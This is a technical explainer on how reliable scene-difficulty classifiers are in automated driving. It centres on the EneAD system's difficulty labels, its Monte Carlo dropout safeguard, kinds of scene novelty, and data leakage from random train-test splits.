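# Reliability of scene classifiers on unfamiliar traffic scenes

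## What scene classifiers do in a driving system

A scene classifier in automated driving is a learned model that assigns a whole traffic scene to a category. The category is often a difficulty level, which ranks how poorly a perception model is likely to do on the scene. For example, an empty motorway in sunshine might get level 1 and a wet junction at night level 4. The driving system then runs a small, fast detection model on easy scenes and a large, slow one on hard scenes, which saves energy and time as long as the levels are right. Engineers can check the levels on scenes like the ones they collected, but the levels may be wrong when the vehicle meets a different kind of scene.

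### From sensor data to a driving decision

Cameras and lidar supply most of the raw data. A camera produces a grid of colour values with no direct measure of distance. A lidar unit sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a point cloud, a set of positions in space where the light struck something. The perception pipeline is the chain of software that turns this data into a list of objects and road features. Its core is a detector, a neural network that outputs a class (such as car or pedestrian), a box marking the position and a score for each object it finds. A car with several sensors also has to combine their information. In early fusion, one detector works on the combined raw data. Late fusion uses a separate detector for each sensor and then merges the resulting boxes.

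The software that makes driving decisions works from this list. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham and Ho, 2026) uses a braking controller simple enough to follow by hand. The controller keeps the objects that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide, calculates the deceleration needed to stop two metres behind the most constraining one, and outputs one of three commands: keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. If the detector misses a cyclist in an otherwise empty corridor, the controller outputs "keep speed". More complete systems track objects from frame to frame, which can compensate for a miss of a frame or two but not for an object that the detector never found.

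Running the strongest detector all the time uses more energy and leaves less time for other processing. In *EcoFusion*, Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque (2022) say that a modern automated car's electronics draw several hundred watts to more than a kilowatt, which together with the extra cooling can cut driving range by over 11.5%. They also measured a fairly small detection network on the Nvidia Drive PX2, a computer built for cars. One camera frame took 0.945 joules and 22 milliseconds, while late fusion of two cameras, lidar and radar took 3.798 joules and 84 milliseconds, about four times as much of each. They take 100 milliseconds as the longest safe gap between processed inputs, so late fusion leaves little time for other processing.

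### What the classifier's output controls

The scene classifier runs before the compute-intensive part of the pipeline. It works on the same images, or on features that the first few network layers have already extracted, and it must use less compute than it saves. Its output can control several settings at once. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose the perception model, the frame rate and the method that fills in skipped frames. Switching a scene to a setting that uses more compute is called escalation.

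A car can also save power by pausing sensors that a scene does not need. In the EcoFusion experiments, the radar draws 24 watts, the lidar 12 and the camera 1.9, and Malawade and colleagues calculated how much power pausing them would save. Their calculation keeps the radar and lidar motors spinning, because a stopped unit needs several seconds to get back up to speed, which may be too long for a car that has just misjudged a scene. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018), a survey of what makes scenes hard for automated cars, lists stronger responses to a bad score: requesting help from cloud computers, slowing down, stopping, or handing control to the human driver.

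### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier learns from a training set, here a collection of scenes that are each labeled with a level. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers hold back other scenes as a test set and report accuracy, the share of test scenes that the trained network gets right. The two sets often come from the same collection, in which case accuracy measures performance only on familiar kinds of scene.

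For every scene the last layer of the network produces one number per level. These raw scores, called logits, can have any size and either sign. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for level $i$. Suppose a four-level classifier gets a picture of a dry suburban street and produces the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1.

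| Level | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2 | 7.39 | 64% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 4 (hardest) | −1 | 0.37 | 3% |

The classifier chooses level 1, and its confidence, the probability it gives to the chosen level, is 64%. Adding 10 to every logit would not change the last column, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The four probabilities always add up to 100%. There is no fifth row for "nothing like the training scenes", so the classifier divides the full probability among levels 1 to 4 even for a photograph of a flooded underpass or of something unrelated to traffic.

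### From easy photographs to models that reason

Routing by difficulty began with ordinary photographs. *Adaptive Feeding* (Zhou, Gao and Wu, 2017) defines an image as easy if a fast detector does at least as well on it as a slow, accurate one, and hard otherwise. About 80% of the images in a standard test collection were easy. The router first runs a third, extremely fast detector, then passes the classes, sizes and scores of its 25 most confident detections to a simple linear classifier, which picks one of the two main detectors. With one pair of detectors, routing matched the slow detector's precision (75.0 against 74.9) and ran at 27 frames a second instead of 19. On street images with pedestrians, the miss rate was 15.2% for the fast detector, 12.0% for the slow one and 12.5% for the routed pair.

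Accuracy was a poor measure of how well the router worked. A classifier that calls every image easy is right about 80% of the time but useless, because the slow detector never runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave each hard image about five times the weight of an easy one in training. The classifier they chose was right on only 75% of images, but it caught 80% of the hard ones. It still sent the other 20% of hard images to the fast detector, even though these were photographs of a familiar kind. The classifier relied mainly on the number of confident detections, treating images with many as hard and images with few as easy. But a fast detector can return few detections either because the road is empty or because it missed objects.

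Later systems predicted errors on whole driving scenes. Guo and colleagues describe a method in which researchers trained a driving model and labelled a scene hazardous if the model's steering and speed strayed too far from the recorded manoeuvre. They then trained a second network to predict that label for new scenes. In the EcoFusion system, a small gate network estimates how large an error each combination of sensors and fusion methods would make on the current scene, and the system runs the combination with the best balance of predicted error and known energy use. On a dataset with fog, snow, rain and night driving, EcoFusion reached a mean average precision (the usual detection score) of 84.3%, against 78.0% for late fusion, and used 60% less energy.

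Malawade and colleagues also computed what a gate with perfect foresight would have done. At the same energy setting, its average error measure was 0.81, compared with 1.09 for the best learned gate, so the learned gate misjudged a fair number of scenes even in familiar kinds of weather. Another version of the gate used no learning and looked up a hand-picked sensor combination for rain, snow, city or motorway. This works only if the list of contexts is finite and complete, and an unfamiliar scene means the list is incomplete.

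Since 2025, a similar choice has appeared in vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and text and output a planned path. Such a model can write out a chain of reasoning before the path or give the path directly. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines both modes. The reasoning is slow, and *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports between 1.31 and 9.31 seconds per plan for its variants.

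Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaThinkDrive*, used difficulty labels to train a model to choose between planning with reasoning and planning without it. They graded each scene by whether the car is near a road boundary and whether some object could affect its driving. A scene is level 1 if neither is true, level 2 if one is, and level 3 if both are. Further training then corrected a label when the other mode gave clearly better paths. The finished model reasoned in 96% of the challenging scenes and skipped reasoning in 84% of the simple ones. It took 0.74 seconds per plan, compared with 0.86 for a model that always reasons and 0.68 for one that never does. It planned without reasoning in the other 4% of challenging scenes, which can be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the model that never reasons misjudged the distance to the car ahead and planned a risky path.

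*STEER* (2026) drops the labels used in earlier work, on the grounds that how difficult a scene looks is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help. A crowded scene may allow a direct answer, while one that looks simple may need several steps of reasoning. When the choice is uncertain during training, the model tries both answering directly and reasoning first on the same scene, and the route that scores better is rewarded. The trained model picks the better route 81.1% of the time. It averages 5.1 seconds per plan, compared with 2.4 without reasoning and 6.7 when it always reasons. The model has no separate scene classifier, but its choice still depends on the softmax probabilities of two opening tokens.

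*CAR-VLA* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels but divides difficulty into complexity, which covers road layout, traffic rules and visibility, and risk, which covers how imminent a conflict with another road user is. Complex but calm scenes get long reasoning, while risky ones get a brief analysis of the main hazard, because a car cutting in leaves no time for more. *DeepSight* (2026) lists construction zones outside the training distribution among the cases that may call for reasoning. This is sensible, but the model has to respond to the zone as unusual before it can begin reasoning about it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, still counts adaptive reasoning cost and safety verification among the central obstacles.

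### Two errors of unequal cost

If the classifier overestimates a scene's difficulty, the system wastes computation by using a high-compute setting on an easy scene. An underestimate sends a hard scene to a low-compute setting, where the detector may miss a road user. Overestimates can also worsen detection or driving. In the EcoFusion measurements, late fusion of every sensor scored slightly below the right-hand camera alone. Pham and Ho found that 34–62% of the escalations that changed the driving loss made it worse, for instance through a false detection that triggered needless braking. Still, wasted energy or an unnecessary slowdown is usually less harmful than a missed pedestrian.

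The asymmetry affects what a system should do with a given set of probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that a scene is hard, $U$ the cost of an underestimate and $O$ the cost of an overestimate. The cheap setting then has an expected cost of $pU$ and the strong one $(1-p)O$, so the strong setting is the better choice whenever

$$p > \frac{O}{O+U}.$$

If an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate, the threshold is 5%. In the table above, levels 3 and 4 together have a probability of 12%, so a system that counts both as hard should escalate even though level 1 is the most probable answer. A system that uses only the most probable level will not escalate. But the rule works only if $p$ is accurate. If the classifier gives a strange and difficult scene a 1% probability of being hard, the system will not escalate, because 1% is below the threshold.

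Xia and colleagues worry that existing classifiers may underestimate the difficulty of unseen scenes and steer perception towards a low-computation setting. Their argument has five premises.

1. The label reflects known scenes. What counts as easy or hard comes from the scenes that engineers collected and the levels they attached to them.
2. A new scene arrives, of a kind absent from that collection.
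3. The classifier stays confident. It gives one level a high probability, so nothing in its output marks the scene as strange.
4. Its error falls on the easy side: the chosen level is lower than the true one.
5. The pipeline acts on that level. It switches to the cheap setting, or stays there, and no other check overrides the choice in time.

If all five hold, the system perceives the scene least carefully when it may need the most care.

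## Difficulty: what the classifier is taught to predict

A scene classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training set, so its difficulty levels mean only what those labels measure. Guo and colleagues found no common metric for how hard a scene is for an automated car. Researchers have measured image quality, the complexity people see in the scene, the danger to road users, and a particular detector's errors, and these measures often give different results.

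How hard a scene is for a detector can differ from how hard it is for a driver, and from how dangerous it is. Suppose forty cars are parked along the kerb of a sunny street, many of them half hidden behind others. The image is sharp, a driver would find the street simple, and nothing is about to cross the car's path, but a detector will probably miss many of the hidden cars. On an empty road in the same sunshine, almost any detector will find a pedestrian standing in the lane 30 metres ahead, but this scene is far more dangerous.

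### Image quality

Xia and colleagues object to classifiers that sort scenes by image quality, which is the absence of distortion such as blur, noise or bad exposure. They think neither the amount of distortion nor a score from human viewers accurately reflects how hard a traffic scene is to perceive.

There is good evidence from outside driving that image quality scores are poor predictors of a classifier's mistakes. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) scored a standard collection of artificially distorted photographs with four common quality measures and recorded whether each of three ordinary image classifiers classified each photograph correctly. They then fitted a simple model that predicts correctness from the quality score alone. They evaluated it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly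 chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and the quality scores gave between 0.48 and 0.60. The likely reason is that the quality measure and the network rely on different features of the image.

Driving images show a similar gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tests detectors on artificially damaged images from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Simulated motion blur made detection much worse, even though it hardly changed the overall distribution of pixel values. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) cites another comparison, with over 30,000 distorted images and 30 models, that also found a substantial discrepancy between image quality for people and for machines.

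Real rain can have the opposite effect, making the picture look worse without lowering the detector's accuracy. In *BEVFusion* (2022), a camera-only detector had a mean average precision of 32.9 on the sunny scenes of nuScenes and 33.7 on the rainy ones, while a lidar-only detector fell from 62.9 to 59.2. This may be partly because of how nuScenes defines rain. Caesar and colleagues count any scene with raindrops on the windshield as rainy, whether or not rain is still falling.

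### Complexity and danger

Deo, Meoli and colleagues, in *On Control Transitions in Autonomous Driving*, measured complexity using ratings from six people with driving experience. The raters watched two-second clips from the front camera of a Tesla in autonomous mode and rated from 1 to 5 how difficult it would be to take over control at the end of each clip. On-ramps, intersections, lane changes and left turns got high ratings, while parking lots, off-ramps and right turns got low ones. Ratings were also higher when there were more vehicles and pedestrians and when the nearest vehicle was closer.

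The raters agreed only moderately. Deo and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Single ratings scored 0.23, or 0.52 after correcting for strict and lenient raters, and the average of all six raters scored 0.87. A panel can therefore produce fairly stable labels, but they reflect how demanding a scene is for a human driver. A parking lot gets a low rating because the driver has few decisions to make, even if it is full of half-hidden cars that a detector will miss.

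Surprisingly, the car's own speed had no effect on the ratings. The raters may have misjudged speed on video, or the faster roads may have had less traffic. But doubling the speed roughly quadruples the braking distance, so failing to detect another car is far more dangerous at 30 metres per second than at 15. A detection score for a single image does not account for speed.

Detection scores have some connection with safety. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated driving system and tested each on 36 routes. Detectors with a higher nuScenes detection score (defined below) drove better, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). They also had fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.91. Xia and colleagues cite this study to support using the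 score.

The study, though, compares detectors by their average results over all routes. It can guide a choice between two detectors, but it does not establish that the scenes where one detector scores badly are the dangerous ones. Schreier and colleagues also tried giving nearby objects more weight in average precision, and its correlation with collisions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. This makes sense because the ordinary score counts all missed cars equally, although one directly ahead matters more than one 60 metres off to the side. Better detection can also lead to worse driving. In a frame from Pham and Ho, the stronger setting detected a bus outside the car's path, and the controller braked hard for it.

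### Difficulty for one detector

A label based on detection errors describes both a scene and a detector. Martí-Pérez (2025), in *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems*, writes the quantity to predict as $V(I,S)$, where $I$ is a camera frame and $S$ is a detection system. Here, $V$ is how well the boxes from $S$ overlap the true boxes around traffic signs. Martí-Pérez proposes using a small model called an assessor to estimate $V$ before the detector runs, from information such as location, weather, blur and contrast, but has not yet reported results.

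The choice of $S$ matters a lot because the same dark street can be extremely hard for one model and almost normal for another. In the tests on damaged nuScenes images, simulated darkness cut a camera-only model's detection score from 0.41 to 0.11. The score for a version of the same model that used both cameras and lidar fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, because the simulation darkened the images but didn't change the lidar data.

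*BEVFusion* reports that a lidar-only detector's score fell from 62.8 by day to 35.4 on real night scenes, although lidar doesn't need daylight. Caesar and colleagues found a similar drop and note that night scenes contain very few objects and that people have trouble annotating objects they can barely see. Some of the measured difficulty may therefore come from the mix of objects or from errors in the reference boxes.

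Other systems avoid relying on one detector's score. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) runs several models on the same scene and treats disagreement between them as a sign of fragile perception. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) measures complexity inside the driving model. It compares the current frame's features with a running average of earlier ones and checks how much the model's decisions changed between the two previous frames. Neither signal requires a human to grade the scene, but a measure of change may miss a problem that stays the same across frames, such as thick fog.

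### The nuScenes detection score

The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, combines how well a detector finds objects with how accurately it describes them. Caesar and colleagues count a detection as a match if the class is right and the centre of its box lies close enough to the true centre on the ground. From the matches they calculate average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. They do this for four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten object classes, and the average is the mean average precision, or mAP. For matched objects only, they also measure five errors $e$ and combine everything in one formula:

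$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{e}\bigl(1-\min(1,e)\bigr)\right]$$

Half of the score comes from mAP and a tenth from each error. An error of 1 or more contributes nothing. The table lists the figures for two 2019 detectors, the camera-based MonoDIS and the lidar-based PointPillars.

| Measure | MonoDIS | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.304 | 0.305 |
| Position error (metres) | 0.74 | 0.52 |
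| Size error (1 minus overlap) | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Orientation error (radians) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Velocity error (metres per second) | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| Attribute error (share wrong, e.g. sitting or standing) | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| **NDS** | **0.384** | **0.453** |

For MonoDIS, mAP contributes 5 × 0.304 = 1.52 and the errors contribute 0.26 + 0.74 + 0.45 + 0 + 0.87 = 2.32, so the score is (1.52 + 2.32) / 10 = 0.384. The two detectors are almost equally good at finding objects, but MonoDIS scores zero for velocity. A scene can therefore get a low score because the detector misses objects or because it misjudges their speed, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

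The score also ignores some objects. The ten classes include cars, pedestrians, bicycles and traffic cones, but Caesar and colleagues leave out animals, debris, strollers and wheelchairs, among others. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) confirms that the protocol also drops annotated objects that returned no lidar or radar signal. A detector that misses a ladder lying in the lane loses no points. If the rest of the scene is simple, an NDS-based label will wrongly mark it as easy, and so will a classifier that reproduces the label perfectly.

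### How EneAD labels its scenes

Xia and colleagues built EneAD, their energy-saving driving system, around this score. They combined the real nuScenes data with a synthetic counterpart from the CARLA driving simulator. The synthetic data imitates the same sensors but has 20 annotated frames a second instead of 2. For each moment, they stitched the six camera views into one picture. They ran a single detector, SparseBEV, on all the pictures and calculated an NDS for each. They then sorted the pictures by score and divided them into four equal groups, numbered as difficulty levels 1 to 4.

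Xia and colleagues almost certainly made a mistake in describing how they sorted the scores. They write that they sorted them in ascending order and then assigned levels 1 to 4 to the groups, which would put the worst-detected scenes in level 1. Elsewhere they state that better detection means a lower level, and the settings they chose for each level are consistent with that.

The levels are relative to the collection because each contains a quarter of the scenes, however easy or hard the whole set is. If engineers collected only dry motorways, the worst quarter of those scenes would be level 4, and the scale would have no higher level for a flooded underpass. Two scenes with nearly identical scores can also get different levels, and the best and worst scenes within level 4 may differ greatly.

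It is also unclear how well NDS works for a single picture. Caesar and colleagues designed it for a whole dataset, where all ten classes appear. Under their rules, a class with no successful detections gets an average precision of 0 and errors of 1. If Xia and colleagues applied those rules picture by picture, a motorway scene with only cars would score about 0.1 even if every car were detected perfectly, because the other nine classes would count as failures. They may have avoided this problem by averaging over only the classes present, but they do not explain what they did.

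The difficulty labels may also depend on which scenes the detector was trained on. *SparseBEV* (2023) follows the usual division of nuScenes into 700 training scenes, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Detectors generally do better on images they were trained on, so if Xia and colleagues ran the published detector on its training scenes as well, some images were labelled easy partly because SparseBEV had trained on them. The classifier would then learn to recognise these scenes as easy, although the detector would do worse on new scenes of the same kind. Xia and colleagues do not state which scenes SparseBEV had trained on.

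### The classifier and its 94.9% accuracy

The classifier uses only camera images and has two parts. The first is Swin-T, a fairly small image network that compares patches of the picture within local windows and produces an encoding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. The second is a classification head, three small layers that turn the encoding into four probabilities. The classifier predicted the right level for 94.9% of the test pictures, compared with 25% for random guessing.

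Xia and colleagues compared Swin-T with three alternatives. ViT, a larger network, reached 95.2% but used more than twice as much energy. ResNet50 used about as much energy as Swin-T and reached 91.3%. The very small MobileNet used about a seventh as much and reached 86.7%. Swin-T is a reasonable compromise on these figures.

The way they divided the data may have inflated all four results. They used four-fifths of the pictures for training and one-fifth for testing, and they do not mention keeping pictures from the same drive together. Neighbouring pictures look nearly the same because they are half a second apart in the real data and a twentieth of a second apart in the synthetic data. If the division was random, 96% of test pictures have at least one neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). High accuracy would then partly reflect memory of particular streets, and accuracy could be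 much lower on drives or kinds of scene that were left out of training entirely.

### What each level switches on

EneAD chooses among four perception models and can skip up to nine frames between runs. For each level, Xia and colleagues searched for the setting that reaches an NDS of 0.74 with the least computation. They used only the synthetic data because the real data has too few annotated frames. The search produced the following settings, shown with the time and distance between runs for a car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

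| Level | Perception model | Frames skipped | Time between runs | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SparseBEV (cameras) | 5 | 0.30 s | 6 m |
| 2 | SparseFusion (cameras and lidar) | 2 | 0.15 s | 3 m |
| 3 | SparseFusion (cameras and lidar) | 0 | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| 4 | BevFusion-e (several camera-and-lidar models combined) | 0 | 0.05 s | 1 m |

The sensors deliver 20 frames a second. At level 1 the system runs SparseBEV on every sixth frame, or once every 0.3 seconds. Between runs, a prediction model estimates where the known vehicles have moved, but it cannot add a vehicle that SparseBEV has not found yet. If a car pulls out of a side road just after a run, it goes undetected for 0.3 seconds. If SparseBEV misses it on the next run, the delay grows to 0.6 seconds, during which the automated car travels 12 metres.

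A level 1 label thus removes both lidar from the perception model and five-sixths of the detector runs. This works for true level 1 scenes partly because Xia and colleagues assigned to that level the scenes on which SparseBEV did best. With a small image network, SparseBEV scores only 0.558 across the nuScenes validation scenes, well below the required 0.74, but it can meet the requirement on the level 1 scenes. There is no reason to expect a score near 0.74 on a hard scene that is labeled level 1 by mistake.

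On level 4 scenes, even BevFusion-e without frame skipping reaches only 0.72, compared with the 0.761 that Xia and colleagues give for it overall. This suggests that scenes that are hard for the camera-only SparseBEV tend to be hard for the combined models too, so the labels apply to those models to some extent. Sending a scene to level 4 gives the best perception available, but that may still fall short of the requirement.

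EneAD used 1.9 to 3.5 times less energy for perception than five other systems, and the car's range grew by 3.9% to 8.5%. In simulated driving, it came within four seconds of a collision about as rarely as a system that always runs a strong model. But for simplicity, Xia and colleagues included only vehicles in the simulation, leaving out pedestrians, traffic cones and other obstacles. None of the systems had a collision, even those with weaker perception, so the collision count cannot show whether the occasional wrong level is dangerous.

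### Monte Carlo dropout

Xia and colleagues added a safeguard for cases where the classifier is unsure. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the network several times on the same input. Each run switches off different units, and the spread of the answers serves as a measure of uncertainty.

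EneAD runs Swin-T once per scene and then runs only the classification head ten times, with half of the units in its dropout layers switched off at random. It averages the ten sets of probabilities and picks the level with the highest average. Let $p_i$ be the probability that pass $i$ gives to this level and $\bar{p}$ the average of the ten. The uncertainty value is their variance:

$$u = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

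If $u$ is greater than 0.02, the system discards the chosen level and uses level 4. If the classifier picks level 1 for a scene that is really level 4, whether the system switches to level 4 depends on how much the ten passes vary.

| Probability of level 1 in the ten passes | Average | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.95, five at 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | Level 1 accepted |
| Five at 0.95, five at 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.0225 | Flagged, level 4 used |
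| All ten at 0.40, each other level at 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | Level 1 accepted |

In the first row the passes agree, so the system accepts the wrong answer. In the second row each pass differs from the average by 0.15, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, just over the threshold. The third row is an extreme case, which shows that the rule measures only how much the passes vary. The classifier gives level 1 a probability of only 40% on every pass, so the variance is zero and the system still uses the least demanding setting. A separate limit on low confidence would catch this case, but EneAD does not have one.

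At high confidence the rule cannot work at all. Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than $p_i$ itself. The variance equals the average of the squares minus $\bar{p}^2$, which gives

$$u \le \bar{p}-\bar{p}^2=\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}).$$

At an average confidence of 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.0196, which is below the threshold. So when the ten passes average at least 98% confidence, they cannot trigger a flag, however much they vary. The safeguard therefore depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong.

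Repeating only the head adds little computation, but all ten passes start from the same encoding. If Swin-T gives an unfamiliar scene nearly the same encoding as an ordinary sunny street, the head will produce nearly the same ten outputs for both. Dropout in the head can reveal uncertainty about which level fits an encoding, but not that the encoding has lost whatever made the scene unusual. Xia and colleagues do not explain how they chose the threshold of 0.02 or report results for other thresholds.

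### Results for flagged scenes

Of the results that the rule flagged, 52.1% were underestimates, 35.6% were overestimates and 12.3% were correct. This means 87.7% of flagged answers were wrong, compared with 5.1% of all answers. On familiar scenes, then, a flag is a very good sign that the classifier has made a mistake. Raising the level to 4 is a sensible response to the underestimates, the largest group. For the overestimates, it wastes more energy because the level was already too high.

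Xia and colleagues do not report how many scenes the rule flagged, so we cannot calculate how many mistakes it missed. We can calculate an upper limit on the flagged share if both results come from the same test set and the 94.9% accuracy refers to answers before the rule changes them. In that case, the classifier was wrong on 5.1% of scenes. Since 87.7% of flagged scenes were mistakes, and flagged mistakes cannot outnumber all mistakes, the rule flagged at most 5.1 / 0.877, or about 5.8% of scenes.

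Below that limit, the published percentages don't show whether the rule catches most of the classifier's mistakes or few of them. The classifier gets about 510 of 10,000 test scenes wrong. The rule caught nearly all of these mistakes if it flagged 580 scenes, but only about 88 if it flagged 100. The percentages also don't show how many of the missed mistakes were underestimates. That number matters most for safety, because those scenes go to a setting that uses fewer resources, with no warning.

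Xia and colleagues also do not test the classifier on a kind of scene absent from its training data. They name underestimation of unseen scenes as a weakness of earlier classifiers and offer the dropout rule as a remedy, but they do not measure this weakness in either those classifiers or their own. A direct test would train the classifier without one kind of scene, such as night scenes, and then count how many night scenes get too low a level with a variance below 0.02.

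## Unseen: how a traffic scene can be new, and how to test for it

A scene is unseen if the training data contains no scenes of its kind. Whether a scene counts as unseen therefore depends on how engineers divide scenes into kinds. Traffic scenes can be new in at least four ways, and a classifier that handles one may fail on another.

### Four kinds of novelty

Fog, or a new camera with a wider lens or different colours, can make the whole picture look different even when the road and the objects on it are familiar. A classifier trained on clear days could detect the change because the unusual contrast or colour appears almost everywhere in the image.

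A new kind of object, such as a loose horse on a suburban street, changes only a small part of the image. If the horse fills 3% of one camera view, it fills 0.5% of a picture stitched from six such views. The horse is still visible, but the classifier may lose it when encoding the whole picture.

A scene can also combine familiar parts in a new way. A training set may contain roadworks, wet roads and night driving, but no roadworks on a wet road at night, where the warning lights reflect off the surface. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, so even a large collection will lack many of them. A classifier could detect a new combination only if its features record which parts occur together.

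Finally, the relation between appearance and difficulty can change. Suppose engineers label night scenes with a camera-and-lidar detector, find most of them easy, and later switch to a camera-only detector that does badly in the dark. The old labels are now wrong, but the camera images are the same, so no classifier can detect the change from them. The engineers have to relabel the scenes and retrain the classifier when they replace the detector.

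In mathematical terms, let $x$ be an image and $y$ its true difficulty level. Then

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

Fog, new objects and new combinations cause covariate shift, a change in $P(x)$, or how common each image is. Replacing the detector causes concept shift, a change in $P(y\mid x)$, or which level belongs to a given image. Research has concentrated on covariate shift. For example, *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance when a detector trained on daytime images was used at night, but it barely explores concept shift.

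### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

Engineers call rare and difficult driving situations corner cases, and usually define them by listing examples. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) instead defines them relative to the model's training data. A new image $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case if $P(x,y)\approx 0$ in that data. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks ordinary but part of it shows something the labels do not cover, such as an unknown animal. In a covariate corner case, the labels still apply but the whole image is unusual, as in fog.

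On this definition, a corner case stops being one once engineers add enough similar scenes to the training set. Fog is a corner case for a model trained only on clear days, but not for one also trained in fog. A known object in an unusual place is a corner case only if the model's output is sensitive to location.

A change of detector fits the general definition but neither of the two types. The image and level 4 are both familiar, but similar images never had level 4 before, so $P(x,y)$ is close to zero even though $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are not.

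The definition also needs a measure of similarity, because a finite collection strictly gives zero probability to every image outside it, including the next frame of the same drive. Schmidt and colleagues avoid this problem by passing images through a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and estimating how common the network's internal features are in the training data.

They tested this measure by adding artificial fog at three densities to clear street images. The table shows how well the measure separated foggy images from clear ones (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) and how well one segmentation model performed in the same fog.

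| Fog density | AUC for noticing the fog | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.68 | 75.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 73.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 68.5 |

Novelty is therefore a matter of degree. Here the fog that did the most harm was also the easiest to detect, but novelty does not always predict failure. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) used a similar novelty measure to predict failures of a planner, the software that chooses the car's path. A failure meant hitting another road user or straying more than two metres on average from the human driver's path. Novelty in the front-camera features predicted these failures no better than guessing (AUC 0.50). Novelty measures were better at predicting errors in a model that maps lanes, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Because a new scene can be easy and a familiar one hard, a test of underestimation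 has to measure novelty and difficulty separately.

### Dangerous manoeuvres and unknown hazards

Safety tests often start from manoeuvres. In *Graph Convolutional Networks for Complex Traffic Scenario Classification*, Hoek (2023) distinguishes a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which develops over time. His seven scenarios come from European vehicle approval rules and include another car cutting in, a stationary vehicle in the lane, and turns at crossings. These can be dangerous, but they are not necessarily new to a classifier, because its training set may contain thousands of cut-ins.

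Schmidt and colleagues therefore do not count a risky situation as a corner case if the training data covers it. Their example is traffic jams, which one earlier scheme classes as an anomaly even though some automated driving systems operate only in traffic jams. According to Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, researchers who work on single images often use "anomaly" to mean an unseen class of object, while those who work on video often use it to mean abnormal behaviour, such as a traffic violation. A scene classifier that works on single images may miss the danger when a vehicle cuts in, because that danger depends on movement.

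The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues note in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* that an early version from 2019 addresses "triggering events", its term for conditions such as overexposure and bad weather. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. An unknown hazardous scenario would make the system behave dangerously, but nobody on the development team has identified it. Developers try to find such scenarios through varied testing, after which they can fix the design or restrict where the system operates. They also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

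"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, which is different from absent from the training data. If engineers know that low sun blinds the camera but have no such images, the classifier has not been trained on the scene, but the hazard is known. If they leave night scenes out of training to test the classifier, they also know what they left out, so the test is only a stand-in for unknown hazards. It is more convincing if they repeat it with several very different kinds of scene.

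### Why a random split of frames does not test novelty

The simplest way to split a dataset is to pool all the frames and assign them at random to training or testing. This causes leakage, meaning that information from the test set gets into training. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) gives the typical case, in which two consecutive, nearly identical video frames end up on opposite sides of the split. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one practitioner described splitting images from several vehicles this way, with 70% for training and 30% for validation, and several colleagues described similar mistakes.

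If EneAD's split was random, each frame had a 20% chance of going into the test set. The chance that all 40 or so annotated frames of a nuScenes recording went into the test set is $0.2^{40}$, or about $10^{-28}$, so practically every recording in the test set would also have frames in the training set. A random split therefore measures how well the classifier labels new frames from recordings it was trained on.

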